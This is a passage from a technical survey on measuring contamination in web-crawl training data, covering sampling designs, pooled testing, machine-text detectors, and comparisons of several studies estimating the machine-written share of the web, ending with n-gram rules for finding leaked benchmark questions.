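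Two-stage sampling, which draws hosts and then pages from each host, can easily miss contaminants confined to a few hosts. If the 4,000 leaked documents in the invented corpus sit on 20 hosts, a sample of 10,000 hosts has a 2% chance of including any of those 20. A simple random sample of 100,000 pages, the same number as ten pages from each sampled host, would have a 33% chance of including a leaked document.

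Clustering also affects how well a check can be validated. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within domains, probably because site templates trigger the detector. A million clean pages from a few hundred hosts therefore constrain the false-positive rate much less tightly than the 3/*m*₀ rule implies.

### Sampling by risk score

Strata treat all documents within a band of scores alike. It is also possible to give each document its own chance of selection, based on a score for how likely it is to be contaminated. Let *N* be the number of documents, *n* the number of draws and *q*ᵢ the probability that any one draw selects document *i*. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the document is contaminated and 0 if it is clean. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the standard estimator for such samples in 1943:

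*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ/(*Nq*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the documents drawn.

Take 1,000 documents, of which 100 have high scores. Half of the draws go to the high-score documents, so *q* is 0.005 for each of them and about 0.00056 for each of the other 900. A contaminated document then counts for 1/(1,000 × 0.005) = 0.2 if its score is high and for 1.8 if its score is low. Suppose 100 draws produce 20 contaminated high-score documents and one contaminated low-score document. The estimate is

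(20 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/100 = 5.8%,

although 21% of the documents drawn are contaminated.

The estimator is right on average because the selection probability cancels. Each draw selects document *i* with probability *q*ᵢ and adds *y*ᵢ/(*Nq*ᵢ), so the document's average contribution is *y*ᵢ/*N* whatever *q*ᵢ is. A bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This holds only if *y*ᵢ comes from examining the document. If the score served as the label, its errors would bias the estimate. Treating every high-score document in the example as contaminated would give an estimate of 10%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

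The cancellation also fails for documents with *q*ᵢ = 0, because they can never enter the sample. If the design in the example skipped low-score documents, the estimate would settle at about 4%, and nothing in the data would show that documents were missing.

Low-score documents need a reasonable chance of selection, not just a non-zero one. The single low-score hit in the example contributes 1.8 of the estimate's 5.8 percentage points. Without it, the estimate would have been 4%, and with a second such hit it would have been 7.6%. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, shows that the best design draws documents in proportion to the square root of their probability of being contaminated. In the example, high-score documents are about 20 times as likely to be contaminated as the others (40% against 2%), so the best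 design would draw each of them about 4.5 times as often, instead of 9 times.

Liu also recommends making a fixed share of the draws, between 10% and 50%, completely at random. With 10%, no hit can count for more than ten times what it would in a simple random sample. The random draws also matter when past results determine which documents to sample next. If past samples found no contamination among documents with a certain score, the estimated risk there can be zero. Without random draws, the next sample would then exclude those documents, and any contamination in them would remain undetected.

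The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow in these designs because the low-score group yields few contaminated documents. In a simulation by Liu with 10,000 samples, it yielded 6.7 on average. About a third of the time it yielded five or fewer, and the calculated standard error was then at least 9% too small.

### The Pinterest system and its use on a crawl

Pinterest has run a system of this kind daily for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues report that it weights each item by its number of views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant that keeps its chance of selection above zero. Items without a score get a typical one. A language model then labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy area, according to the written policy. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling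 by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. Multiplying each item's sampling weight by its score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of positives in the sample to 20%, but it made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The interval widened because a few items with extreme weights dominated the estimate. When they made the score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

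Errors by the labelling model matter more in a weighted sample. In the small example above, mislabelling one clean low-score document as contaminated would have added 1.8 percentage points to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the labeller's error rates on documents sampled in the same way and apply the same weights.

The Pinterest system and the study by Wei and colleagues both deal with content on platforms, so their methods need adapting for a crawl. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, but a crawl doesn't record views. An estimate for a crawl could instead weight documents equally, by token count, or by the number of copies in the training mix. Weighting by copies comes closest to what a model learns from.

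Labels are also harder to obtain. A reader can usually recognise a personal attack, and can confirm a leaked question by comparing it with the benchmark, but can't reliably tell who or what wrote a page, or why. For machine-written text, the labels in the sample may therefore come from a detector with substantial error rates. If the same detector also produces the score used to choose documents, there is no independent check on its mistakes.

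The largest difference between moderating platforms and measuring contamination is how rare the target is. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 4.1% of the comments that the keyword filter left in place were toxic, while leaked questions may occur in only a few documents per million. At such low rates, a score that misses a quarter of the contaminated documents still leaves millions of labels to collect, as in the stratified example. Platforms also have many confirmed violations on which to train their scores, but few confirmed examples of planted text exist.

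### Scanning everything and checking the hits

For leaked questions and known planted phrases, it is often practical to run a check on the whole corpus and examine the documents it flags. This works well when the check takes little compute per document and raises few false alarms. If it flags too many documents to read, a random sample of them is enough. In the invented corpus, a check with 75% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 3 per million would flag about 6,000 documents, half of them correctly. Reading a random 1,000 of these would estimate the correct share to within about 3 percentage points.

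The confirmed hits give a lower bound on the prevalence, because the check misses some documents. Sampling the unflagged documents could in principle show how many it misses, but showing that they contain fewer than 3,000 leaked documents would require labeling a million of them and finding no leaks. Seeded documents are usually a more practical way to estimate the number missed.

When the contaminant is more common, labelling both flagged and unflagged documents is feasible. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes*, consider a medical condition with 10% prevalence and a flag with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If half of 500 labels go to flagged records, the sample contains 134 cases on average. A random sample would need 1,340 labels to find as many. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here, because false alarms quickly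 dilute the flagged group.

A sample that finds more cases can still give a worse prevalence estimate. Tan and Heagerty wanted cases for training classifiers, and splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged records is good for that. For estimating prevalence, the even split would have a standard error of 1.46 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.34 points of a simple random sample of 500. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged records, which make up 91.5% of the total but receive only half of the labels. Neyman allocation would put about 80 labels on flagged records and reduce the standard error to 1.20 points.

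### Examining the neighbours of each hit

Adaptive cluster sampling, which the statistician Steven Thompson introduced in 1990, starts with a random sample. When a document in the sample is contaminated, the researcher examines its neighbours, such as other pages on the same host or near-duplicates elsewhere. If any of those are contaminated, the researcher examines their neighbours too, and stops when no new contaminated documents appear.

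Suppose a random sample of 1,000 pages contains one page with a leaked question, and a search of the same host finds 199 more pages with it. Counting all 200 as if they had been sampled at random would greatly exaggerate the prevalence. Any of the 200 pages would have led to the whole group, so the sample was about 200 times as likely to find this group as to find a single isolated page. Correcting for this brings the estimate back to about 1 in 1,000, the rate in the original sample.

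Following up hits adds almost nothing to the precision of the prevalence estimate when the units are single pages and the sample is a small part of the corpus. It can help when the units are hosts and the quantity measured is the number of contaminated pages on each, because averaging over a group of related hosts smooths out large differences between them. In a crawl, it is mainly useful for finding out how large an incident is and collecting varied examples for testing a check.

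The amount of work is unpredictable, since one contaminated page on a content farm could lead to a million more pages to examine. Stopping early limits the work but biases the corrected estimate unless the correction accounts for the stopping rule. The method also does not help find isolated contaminated pages that the first sample missed.

### Combining snapshots

Repeated snapshots show how prevalence changes and provide more pages in which to find something rare. If two snapshots give estimates with the same variance σ² and independent errors, the average of the estimates has half the variance. If the errors have correlation *c*, the average has variance σ²(1 + *c*)/2. At a correlation of 0.8, adding the second snapshot reduces the variance by only 10%.

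Small random samples drawn separately from two snapshots have nearly independent sampling errors, even if many pages appear in both snapshots. The errors become correlated when the same hosts enter both samples, for instance because the design selects hosts by a hash of their names or always includes the largest ones. Detectors also tend to repeat their mistakes on unchanged pages, and averaging snapshots doesn't remove those mistakes. Dobi and colleagues face the same problem when they average seven days of estimates, so they treat the sevenfold reduction in variance as a best case and check it against past data.

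Revisiting the same hosts helps detect a trend because it makes the two estimates correlated. The variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − *c*), so a correlation *c* of 0.8 reduces it by 80%. New hosts are better for estimating an average level.

Pooling snapshots can also change the population without anyone noticing. If ten snapshots each contain the same 900 human-written pages and 100 new machine-written pages that disappear before the next snapshot, machine-written pages make up 10% of every snapshot and of all captures. Deduplicating across the snapshots leaves 900 human-written pages and 1,000 machine-written ones, so the machine-written share rises to 53%. Developers who combine and deduplicate many snapshots, as the Olmo team did, train on something closer to this deduplicated collection. Estimating the machine-written share of such a collection from a sample of captures requires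 dividing each page's weight by the number of times it was captured.

### Testing documents in pools

Robert Dorfman proposed pooled blood tests in 1943 as a cheaper way to screen army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes samples from *k* people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each person separately. At prevalence *p*, this takes an average of 1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ tests per person. With a prevalence of 1% and pools of 11, that is about 0.2 tests per person, or 80% fewer than testing everyone separately. At a prevalence of 4 per million, pools of 500 would reduce the number of tests by 99.6%.

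Exact text matching suits batches of documents because the other documents in a batch don't dilute a match. A search can still find a copied test question when its document is one of 500 in a file. Markers between documents are needed to prevent false matches across the boundaries. Joining documents saves little time by itself, since search time is proportional to file length. Building an index for each large batch saves time because the search can look up the question once per batch and open only the batches that contain it.

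Pools can also give a prevalence estimate without retesting. If a share *r* of randomly composed pools of *k* documents contains a match, the estimated prevalence is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*k*). For example, if 4 of 1,000 pools contain a match and each pool holds 1,000 documents, the estimate is about 4 per million documents. The pools have to be random because, if each one came from a single host, many leaked documents could fall into the same pool and count only once.

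A classifier that judges a text's overall style works poorly on pooled pages, because one machine-written page among 500 barely changes the average it relies on. Combining pages helps only when they are likely to share an origin. He and Govindan scored pages separately and then combined the scores for each host. Their method missed about 15% of the mostly machine-written hosts in their test data when it used one page per host, and 1.5% when it used 15.

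## Measuring machine-written text in web crawls

Publishers rarely disclose that a language model helped to write a page, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Detectors classify one text at a time. Some are trained on labelled examples, while others measure how predictable the text is to language models. Researchers can also estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection from its word frequencies, without classifying each document.

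### Classifiers that learn from examples

A supervised classifier learns from texts whose origin is known. The main studies of machine-written text on the web all use classifiers from Pangram Labs, a company that sells detection software. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the free versions of these classifiers in *EditLens*. They measured how much a language model had changed a human-written text by comparing the edited version with the original, and checked these measurements against people's judgements. They then trained a model to predict the amount of editing from the edited text alone, because no original is available for a page on the web.

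The open Pangram model returns a score from 0 (entirely human-written) to 1 (entirely machine-written), and the user chooses a cut-off. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human writing, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited text, and higher scores as generated text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a 2026 study of English pages, uses a cut-off of 0.2, so it counts most edited text along with generated text. Even edited text has a recognisable vocabulary. In the stylometric study, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent.

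Pangram's commercial detector divides a text into windows and labels each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scores a book by the share of its windows with any label other than human-written. The rule for combining windows matters for long texts. If 0.1% of human-written windows are falsely flagged, and a text counts as partly machine-written when at least one window is flagged, a human-written book of 300 windows has a 26% chance of being counted as partly machine-written.

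Pangram does well in published comparisons. It ranked first of seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged any of 200 human-written texts. But by the 3/*n* rule, zero false positives in 200 texts only shows that the false-positive rate is below about 1.5%, which could still be too high for parts of the web where machine writing is rare.

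### Detectors that measure predictability

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word that comes next. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does simple or formulaic human writing. An unusual subject can raise the perplexity of either kind of text.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, detects machine-written text using two related language models. It divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other. A low ratio suggests machine writing, and the usual cut-off is 0.85. The method needs no labelled examples, so its developers don't have to choose which text generators to collect them from. Its accuracy varies with the pair of models used. Visokay and colleagues rejected a version built on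 Qwen2.5-7B because, given a machine-written and a human-written English text, it identified the machine-written one only 70% of the time. They kept a version built on Falcon-7B.

Web formatting can also change a detector's score. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran Binoculars on the same machine-written texts with and without surrounding HTML. Binoculars flagged all of the plain texts but only 88.6% of those in HTML. Pangram's scores didn't change.

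The two kinds of detector disagree most about text that people and models wrote together, so the choice of detector partly determines what counts as machine-written. Of 258 such essays and scientific texts, the open Pangram model flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters machine-written. The Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the documents that were less than one-quarter machine-written.

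### Word frequencies across a whole collection

Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2024, in a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. Suppose a word appears at rate *h* in human writing and at rate *m* in machine writing. If a share *α* of a collection is machine-written, the word's rate in the whole collection should be

*o* = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αm*.

If a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 11% of machine-written ones and 3% of all sentences in the collection, the machine-written share *α* is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. With many words, the researcher finds the single *α* that best fits all their rates. This works even when it is unclear whether a person or a machine wrote a particular sentence.

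Liang and colleagues applied the method to scientific papers in 2025. Elazar and Antoniak combined it with Pangram in a 2026 study of research preprints, correcting Pangram's results for false positives and misses. Scientific papers and preprints suit the method because they resemble one another and many older ones are available for estimating *h*. A web crawl mixes recipes, product listings and court judgments, so a change in subject matter can look like a change in authorship.

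The machine rate *m* can also change. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), who carried out the Pew study, tracked 27 words and phrases typical of language models, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The combined rate of these words rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 28.2 in the second half of 2025. It then fell to 26.0 in 2026, even though the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. An estimator based on those words, with *h* and *m* fixed, would have shown a decline in machine writing. Newer models may use these words less, or people may remove them.

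### Five million pages from 71 snapshots

Visokay and colleagues produced the most thorough estimate for the web by analysing 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains. The pages come from all 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and each has at least 500 characters of main text.

In every snapshot, they divided domains into six strata by PageRank, which measures a domain's centrality by how many other domains link to it and how central those domains are. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top stratum, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. They sampled domains from the other strata, then pages within each domain. The lowest two strata include the sites of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The least central stratum, the tail, contains 90% of domains and about two-fifths of eligible pages.

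To correct for the uneven sampling, the team estimated prevalence separately for each combination of language, text length, centrality and domain ending, then weighted each estimate by the number of eligible pages in that combination.

The researchers tested five detectors and used two for the estimate. The open Pangram model scored every page, and Binoculars scored pages that were at least partly in English. The commercial Pangram 4 was more accurate but expensive, and it tended to miss the same texts as the open model. Treating its scores as independent evidence would have made the estimate look more certain than it was, so the researchers used it only for checks.

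### Old crawls as a negative control

A negative control is a sample known to lack what a test is looking for, so any positive result in it must be false. As their negative control, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022, when machine-written text was rare on the web. A snapshot preserves each page as it was on the day of capture, so it cannot contain machine-written text added later.

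The control showed that the benchmark results were not a reliable guide to performance on web pages. The team had set each detector's English cut-off to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. At that cut-off, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in the old crawls and 28.5% of bilingual pages, where Common Crawl had detected English and another language. The table shows how the rates varied.

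| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---:|---:|
| English-only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, at least 1,800 characters | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English-only, most central domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |

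Bilingual pages are a quarter of all eligible pages. At a false-positive rate of 28.5%, they alone would produce false flags on about 7% of eligible pages. Many of the false positives probably come from site templates, which are rare in benchmarks made of essays, news articles and abstracts.

To test whether the flagged pages really were early machine writing, the team ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from the old crawls. The open model had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593. If many of the 1,593 had been machine-written, Pangram 4 would probably have flagged at least some of them, though the evidence isn't fully independent because both detectors come from the same company.

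The team measured sensitivity on benchmark collections, excluding those a detector had been trained on. Including them would have raised the open model's measured sensitivity on fully generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9%.

### Estimating prevalence and errors together

With one detector and known error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the prevalence. Visokay and colleagues instead built a Bayesian model that estimates prevalence and error rates at the same time. It starts from the assumption that each page is either machine-written or not, and that each detector flags it with a probability that depends on which is true. For detectors with sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ and false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the share of pages that both flag is

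*ps*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁*f*₂.

Similar expressions give the shares that one or neither detector flags. The model estimates *p*, *s* and *f* from the flags in all 71 snapshots and the benchmark results. It allows prevalence to change smoothly over time and to differ between kinds of pages. It also allows each detector's error rates to shift once after 2021, since the web and the text generators have changed.

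The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6% of eligible pages, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The share of pages containing machine-written text rises steadily from 11.6% in the most central stratum to 27.5% in the tail. The two least central strata account for 79% of the total increase since December 2021. Machine-written text appears on 32.8% of English-only pages, compared with 20.2% of bilingual pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. Among domain endings, .com has the highest share at 29.5%, while .edu and .gov have 6.1% and 5.8%. Giving every group the same mix of other characteristics changes these figures only slightly.

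The estimated prevalence of machine-written text is about twice as high among pages of at least 300 words as among shorter ones. This comparison is less reliable because the model assumes that a detector is equally sensitive at every length, while detectors generally miss more machine-written text when the text is short.

### How much the 24% depends on assumptions

The estimate for pages with no English relies on the open Pangram model alone. On a benchmark of eight non-English languages, that model caught only 36.3% of machine-written texts, while Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts. At the open model's detection rate, each correctly flagged page represents nearly three machine-written pages. The benchmark texts were generated by models from 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the web sample are in languages that no validation set covered.

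Visokay and colleagues therefore treat 36.3% as a minimum, and their fitted model raises the estimate to about 55% for recent pages. For pages with no English, the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on how much the model allows the error rates to shift and vary. These pages make up 37% of eligible pages, so the range changes the overall figure by about two percentage points.

The detector's sensitivity on English pages may matter more. In the fitted model, sensitivity plus specificity minus one reaches 0.97 for some groups of English pages, which requires a sensitivity of at least 97%. The estimated shift after 2021 lowers sensitivity to about 93%, still much higher than the benchmark average of 72.5%. If the detector caught only 72.5% of machine-written English pages on the web, the same flags would imply a prevalence of about 42% on English-only pages, instead of 32.8%. The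 higher sensitivity could be right, because the benchmarks consist largely of older generators' output and may be a poor guide to current text. Still, the narrow interval around 24% does not reflect the large disagreement between the benchmarks and the fitted model.

Binoculars does little to settle the question. On benchmarks it caught between 34% and 73% of machine-written English texts, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open Pangram model flagged. If it caught 34% of machine-written pages on the web, only between a sixth and a third of Pangram's flags could be correct. Under the fitted model, Binoculars instead misses most machine-written pages. Its estimated sensitivity before 2022 was 4.6%, close to its false-positive rate of 3.0%. It was clearly better than chance on only 68% of the pages it scored.

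That explanation is plausible. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars had more trouble with text in HTML and with text by Anthropic's Claude models. But it means the 24% depends almost entirely on the open Pangram model. The Bayesian model also treats the two detectors' misses as independent, when they are correlated. Visokay and colleagues say this probably makes the estimate too low, by an amount they haven't measured.

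An error in the opposite direction appears at the start of the series. The model estimates that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in each stratum were already machine-written in 2019, and about 1.9% of all pages in December 2021. These estimates are very unlikely to be right, because Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages. The model seems to have counted some of the open detector's false positives as machine-written pages. If the same excess persists in 2026, removing it would lower that year's estimate from about 24% to 22%.

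The most important assumption is that error rates shifted once, after 2021. Once machine-written pages are common, a higher flagged share could come from more machine writing or from more false positives, and the flags alone don't show which. Without a shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. When the team let the false-positive rate change gradually in a smaller pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how fast the rate could change. Neither the gradual change nor the single shift clearly fit the pilot data better.

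Some outside evidence favours a real increase. The Pew Research Center ran another commercial version, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages from seven crawls. It flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and the share it flagged rose over time much as the open model's did. A rising false-positive rate in the open model alone wouldn't explain the rise in Pangram 3.3's results.

The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the estimate of overall prevalence. In all 15 versions of the model that allowed a shift and a time trend, prevalence rose from the most central stratum to the least central, and .com had the highest prevalence of any domain ending. The stated intervals are probably still too narrow, because the model doesn't account for similarity between pages on the same domain.

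### Three other estimates

For the Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran the open Pangram model on them. The model flagged 10% of pages from the July 2026 crawl and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% figure may not hold for the rest of the web.

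The study reports the raw share of pages flagged, without correcting for errors. The open model agreed with Pangram 3.3 on 96% of the pages that both scored, but mostly on pages that neither flagged. Kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5.4%, and that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other.

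Dolezal and colleagues studied newly published pages rather than all the pages in a crawl. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, taking no more than one from each host. From each page they kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. The share of these pages that Pangram v3 classified as machine-generated or machine-assisted rose from zero before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

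They didn't correct for detector errors either. Their accuracy tests used only 20 human-written texts per length band, and finding no false positives in a sample that small is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. Pages from before ChatGPT serve as a small negative control, and the near-absence of flags on them is better evidence that false positives were rare.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies attract traffic from search engines and chatbots. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and classed 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily machine-written. The share had been close to 50% for five quarters. Graphite, which has a commercial interest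 in the conclusion, suggests that growth stopped because such articles do poorly in search results.

Graphite also tested its detectors on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT, and they flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. These rates are much higher than Pangram 4's 0.01% on old crawls. One possible reason is that Graphite selected articles by the publication date on the page, and sites can rewrite an article without changing its date or backdate a new one. Some of the flagged articles may therefore be machine-written. Selecting pages by the date they were captured avoids this problem.

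| Study | Pages covered | Date | Counted as machine-written | Correction for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | Generated or edited | False positives and misses | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram score of at least 0.2 | None | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram score of at least 0.2 | None | 35% |
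| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per host | Mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | None | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | Mostly machine-written | None | 50% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. A crawl in 2026 still contains many pages from before 2022, which lower the machine-written share. In the Pew sample, 10% of all pages were flagged, compared with 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The two figures would be consistent if newer pages made up about 29% of the crawl and all of them had the same rate as the dated ones.

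Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but the match with the Pew figure is partly a coincidence. They measured pages that were new in mid-2025, while the Pew figure covers everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026, including pages from 2023, when machine writing was less common.

Pew's estimate of 10% and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% both describe whole crawls, about a month apart, so age can't explain the difference. The gap is larger for English pages alone, which are what Pew sampled. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for those pages, or about 28% if bilingual pages count as English.

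The denominator explains more of the gap. Pew didn't exclude pages with little main text or separate the main text from menus and other boilerplate. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of English pages under those conditions. That is still 3 to 9 points above Pew's 10%, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

The different cut-offs could explain some of the remaining gap. Pew's cut-off flagged about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT, while the other study's flagged 4.5%. A stricter cut-off that removed 3 or 4 points of false positives would bring the lower end of the range close to 10%, but not the upper end. Differences in text extraction may also have affected the scores. Separating the two effects would require running both cut-offs on the same pages.

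Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite both studied new English text, yet Graphite's figure for the first quarter of 2025 was already 49.6%. Graphite counted only articles that were mostly machine-written, while Dolezal and colleagues also counted assisted text, so the definitions don't explain Graphite's higher figure. The choice of pages is a more likely cause. Graphite included only pages marked up as articles, a kind of tagging that helps search engines and is probably more common on sites that publish for search traffic. It also allowed many articles from one site, while Dolezal and colleagues took only one page per host, so content farms count for more in Graphite's figure.

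Correcting for detector errors hardly changes Graphite's result. The Rogan–Gladen formula lowers it from 49.9% to 49.6%, using the error rates that the firm measured. Those rates may be too low, since Graphite measured misses on articles that three models wrote from a simple prompt, with no human revision.

The trends are harder to reconcile. If half of new pages were machine-written and that share had stopped growing, the machine-written share of all pages should still rise, but more and more slowly. Visokay and colleagues found that the rise was accelerating. In the Pew data, the share of .com pages flagged also rose faster over time, by 1.2 points between the two halves of 2025 and by 2.7 points from the second half of 2025 to 2026. Machine writing may be spreading to pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions, or site owners may be revising old pages with language models.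 None of the four studies tests these explanations.

All four studies use some version of Pangram, so their agreement on a steep rise is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent detectors would be. Graphite's results with GPTZero and Copyleaks strengthen the evidence because both detectors show a similar trend.

### From flags to prevalence by hand

The Pew study reports the share of pages flagged as machine-written for each domain ending, which allows a simple correction for false positives. The open Pangram model flagged 9.35% of 41,116 .com pages from 2026 and about 1.07% of 52,568 .com pages from 2021. The 2021 pages predate ChatGPT, so their flagged share can serve as the false-positive rate.

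Sensitivity has to be taken from another source, and Visokay and colleagues report a benchmark average of 72.5%, although they used a different cut-off. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share gives 8.28 percentage points. Dividing that by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, 71.43 points, gives a prevalence of 11.6%.

The correction raises the estimate because the detector's misses outnumber its false alarms. With 41,116 pages, sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Uncertainty about sensitivity is much larger, because the open model caught between 66% and 100% of machine-written English texts in different benchmarks. Those two sensitivities give prevalences of 12.8% and 8.4%, respectively. Both are far below the 29.5% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for .com pages, so detector errors explain little of the difference between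 the two studies.

The same calculation for other domain endings gives the following results. The intervals include sampling error in both years but no uncertainty about sensitivity.

| Domain ending | Flagged in 2021 | Flagged in 2026 | Corrected prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| .com | 1.07% | 9.35% | 11.6% | 11.2% to 12.0% |
| .org | 0.91% | 4.59% | 5.1% | 4.4% to 5.9% |
| .edu | 0.46% | 1.03% | 0.8% | 0.0% to 1.5% |
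| .gov | 0.35% | 0.76% | 0.6% | −0.5% to 1.6% |

### Government and university pages

The .gov row is based on five flagged pages out of 669 in 2026, compared with three out of 852 in 2021. These counts are too small to distinguish a prevalence of 1% from zero. The .edu result is slightly clearer, but its interval would probably include zero if it were adjusted for the similarity of pages on the same host.

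Sampling more pages would reduce the sampling error, but the detector would still be unsuitable for measuring such low rates. At the cut-off Visokay and colleagues used, the open model had a false-positive rate of 3.4% on English .gov pages. If 1% of .gov pages were machine-written and the detector caught 72.5% of them, it would flag about 4.1% of all pages, and more than four in five of those flags would be false.

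The estimate would then depend on knowing the false-positive rate very precisely. An error of 0.7 percentage points in that rate would change the estimated prevalence by one point, enough to double it or reduce it to zero. Old crawls are enough to measure the rate that precisely for 2021, but not for 2026. In the Bayesian model, a typical shift after 2021 could move a false-positive rate of 3.4% down to 2.1% or up to 5.5%. On .com pages, where prevalence is many times higher, an error of this size matters much less.

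This may help explain why the two studies disagree so strongly about official sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for .gov, about ten times the corrected Pew figure. Their estimate covers only pages with enough main text. If the excluded pages contained no machine writing and were as common on .gov as elsewhere, the estimate would fall to 3.4%, still above the Pew interval. Their model also estimates that 1.8% of .gov pages were machine-written in December 2021, which is hard to believe given the Pangram 4 check. The model applies one time trend to all domain endings, with limited adjustments for each, so the steep rise on .com pages may be raising the .gov estimate.

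A detector with far fewer false positives would be a better choice for these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old pages, which puts its false-positive rate below about 0.04%, and it caught about 87% of machine-written texts in a large English benchmark. If it performed as well on .gov pages and 1% of them were machine-written, more than 95% of its flags would be correct. Estimating the prevalence to within 20% would take about 11,000 pages, or more if many came from the same hosts. Checking the false-positive rate on .gov pages would also require old .gov captures, because the 20,100 control pages came from the whole web and probably included few government sites.

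## Finding benchmark questions in a corpus

Most benchmarks are public, so anyone looking for leaked questions already has their text. A program can compare every question with every document in a corpus, without sampling. The result depends mostly on the matching rule, which determines how much of a question must appear in a document, and in what form, to count as leaked.

### Matching rules

Searching for a whole question as one string misses any copy with a changed comma or a missing word, so most rules look for shorter pieces. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) lists the rules that developers disclosed in nine model reports. The most common is a shared run of 13 words or tokens (a 13-gram), which OpenAI used for GPT-3. DeepSeek used runs of 10 for R1, and Anthropic used runs of 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI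 searched for strings of 50 characters. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions comparing meaning as well as wording, and it gives no details.

Shorter pieces find more of the edited copies but also produce more accidental matches. A rule must also specify how many pieces have to match. Some rules flag a question if it shares a single piece with the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* uses an overlap score, which is the share of a question's 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, that occur somewhere in the corpus. A question is clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above.

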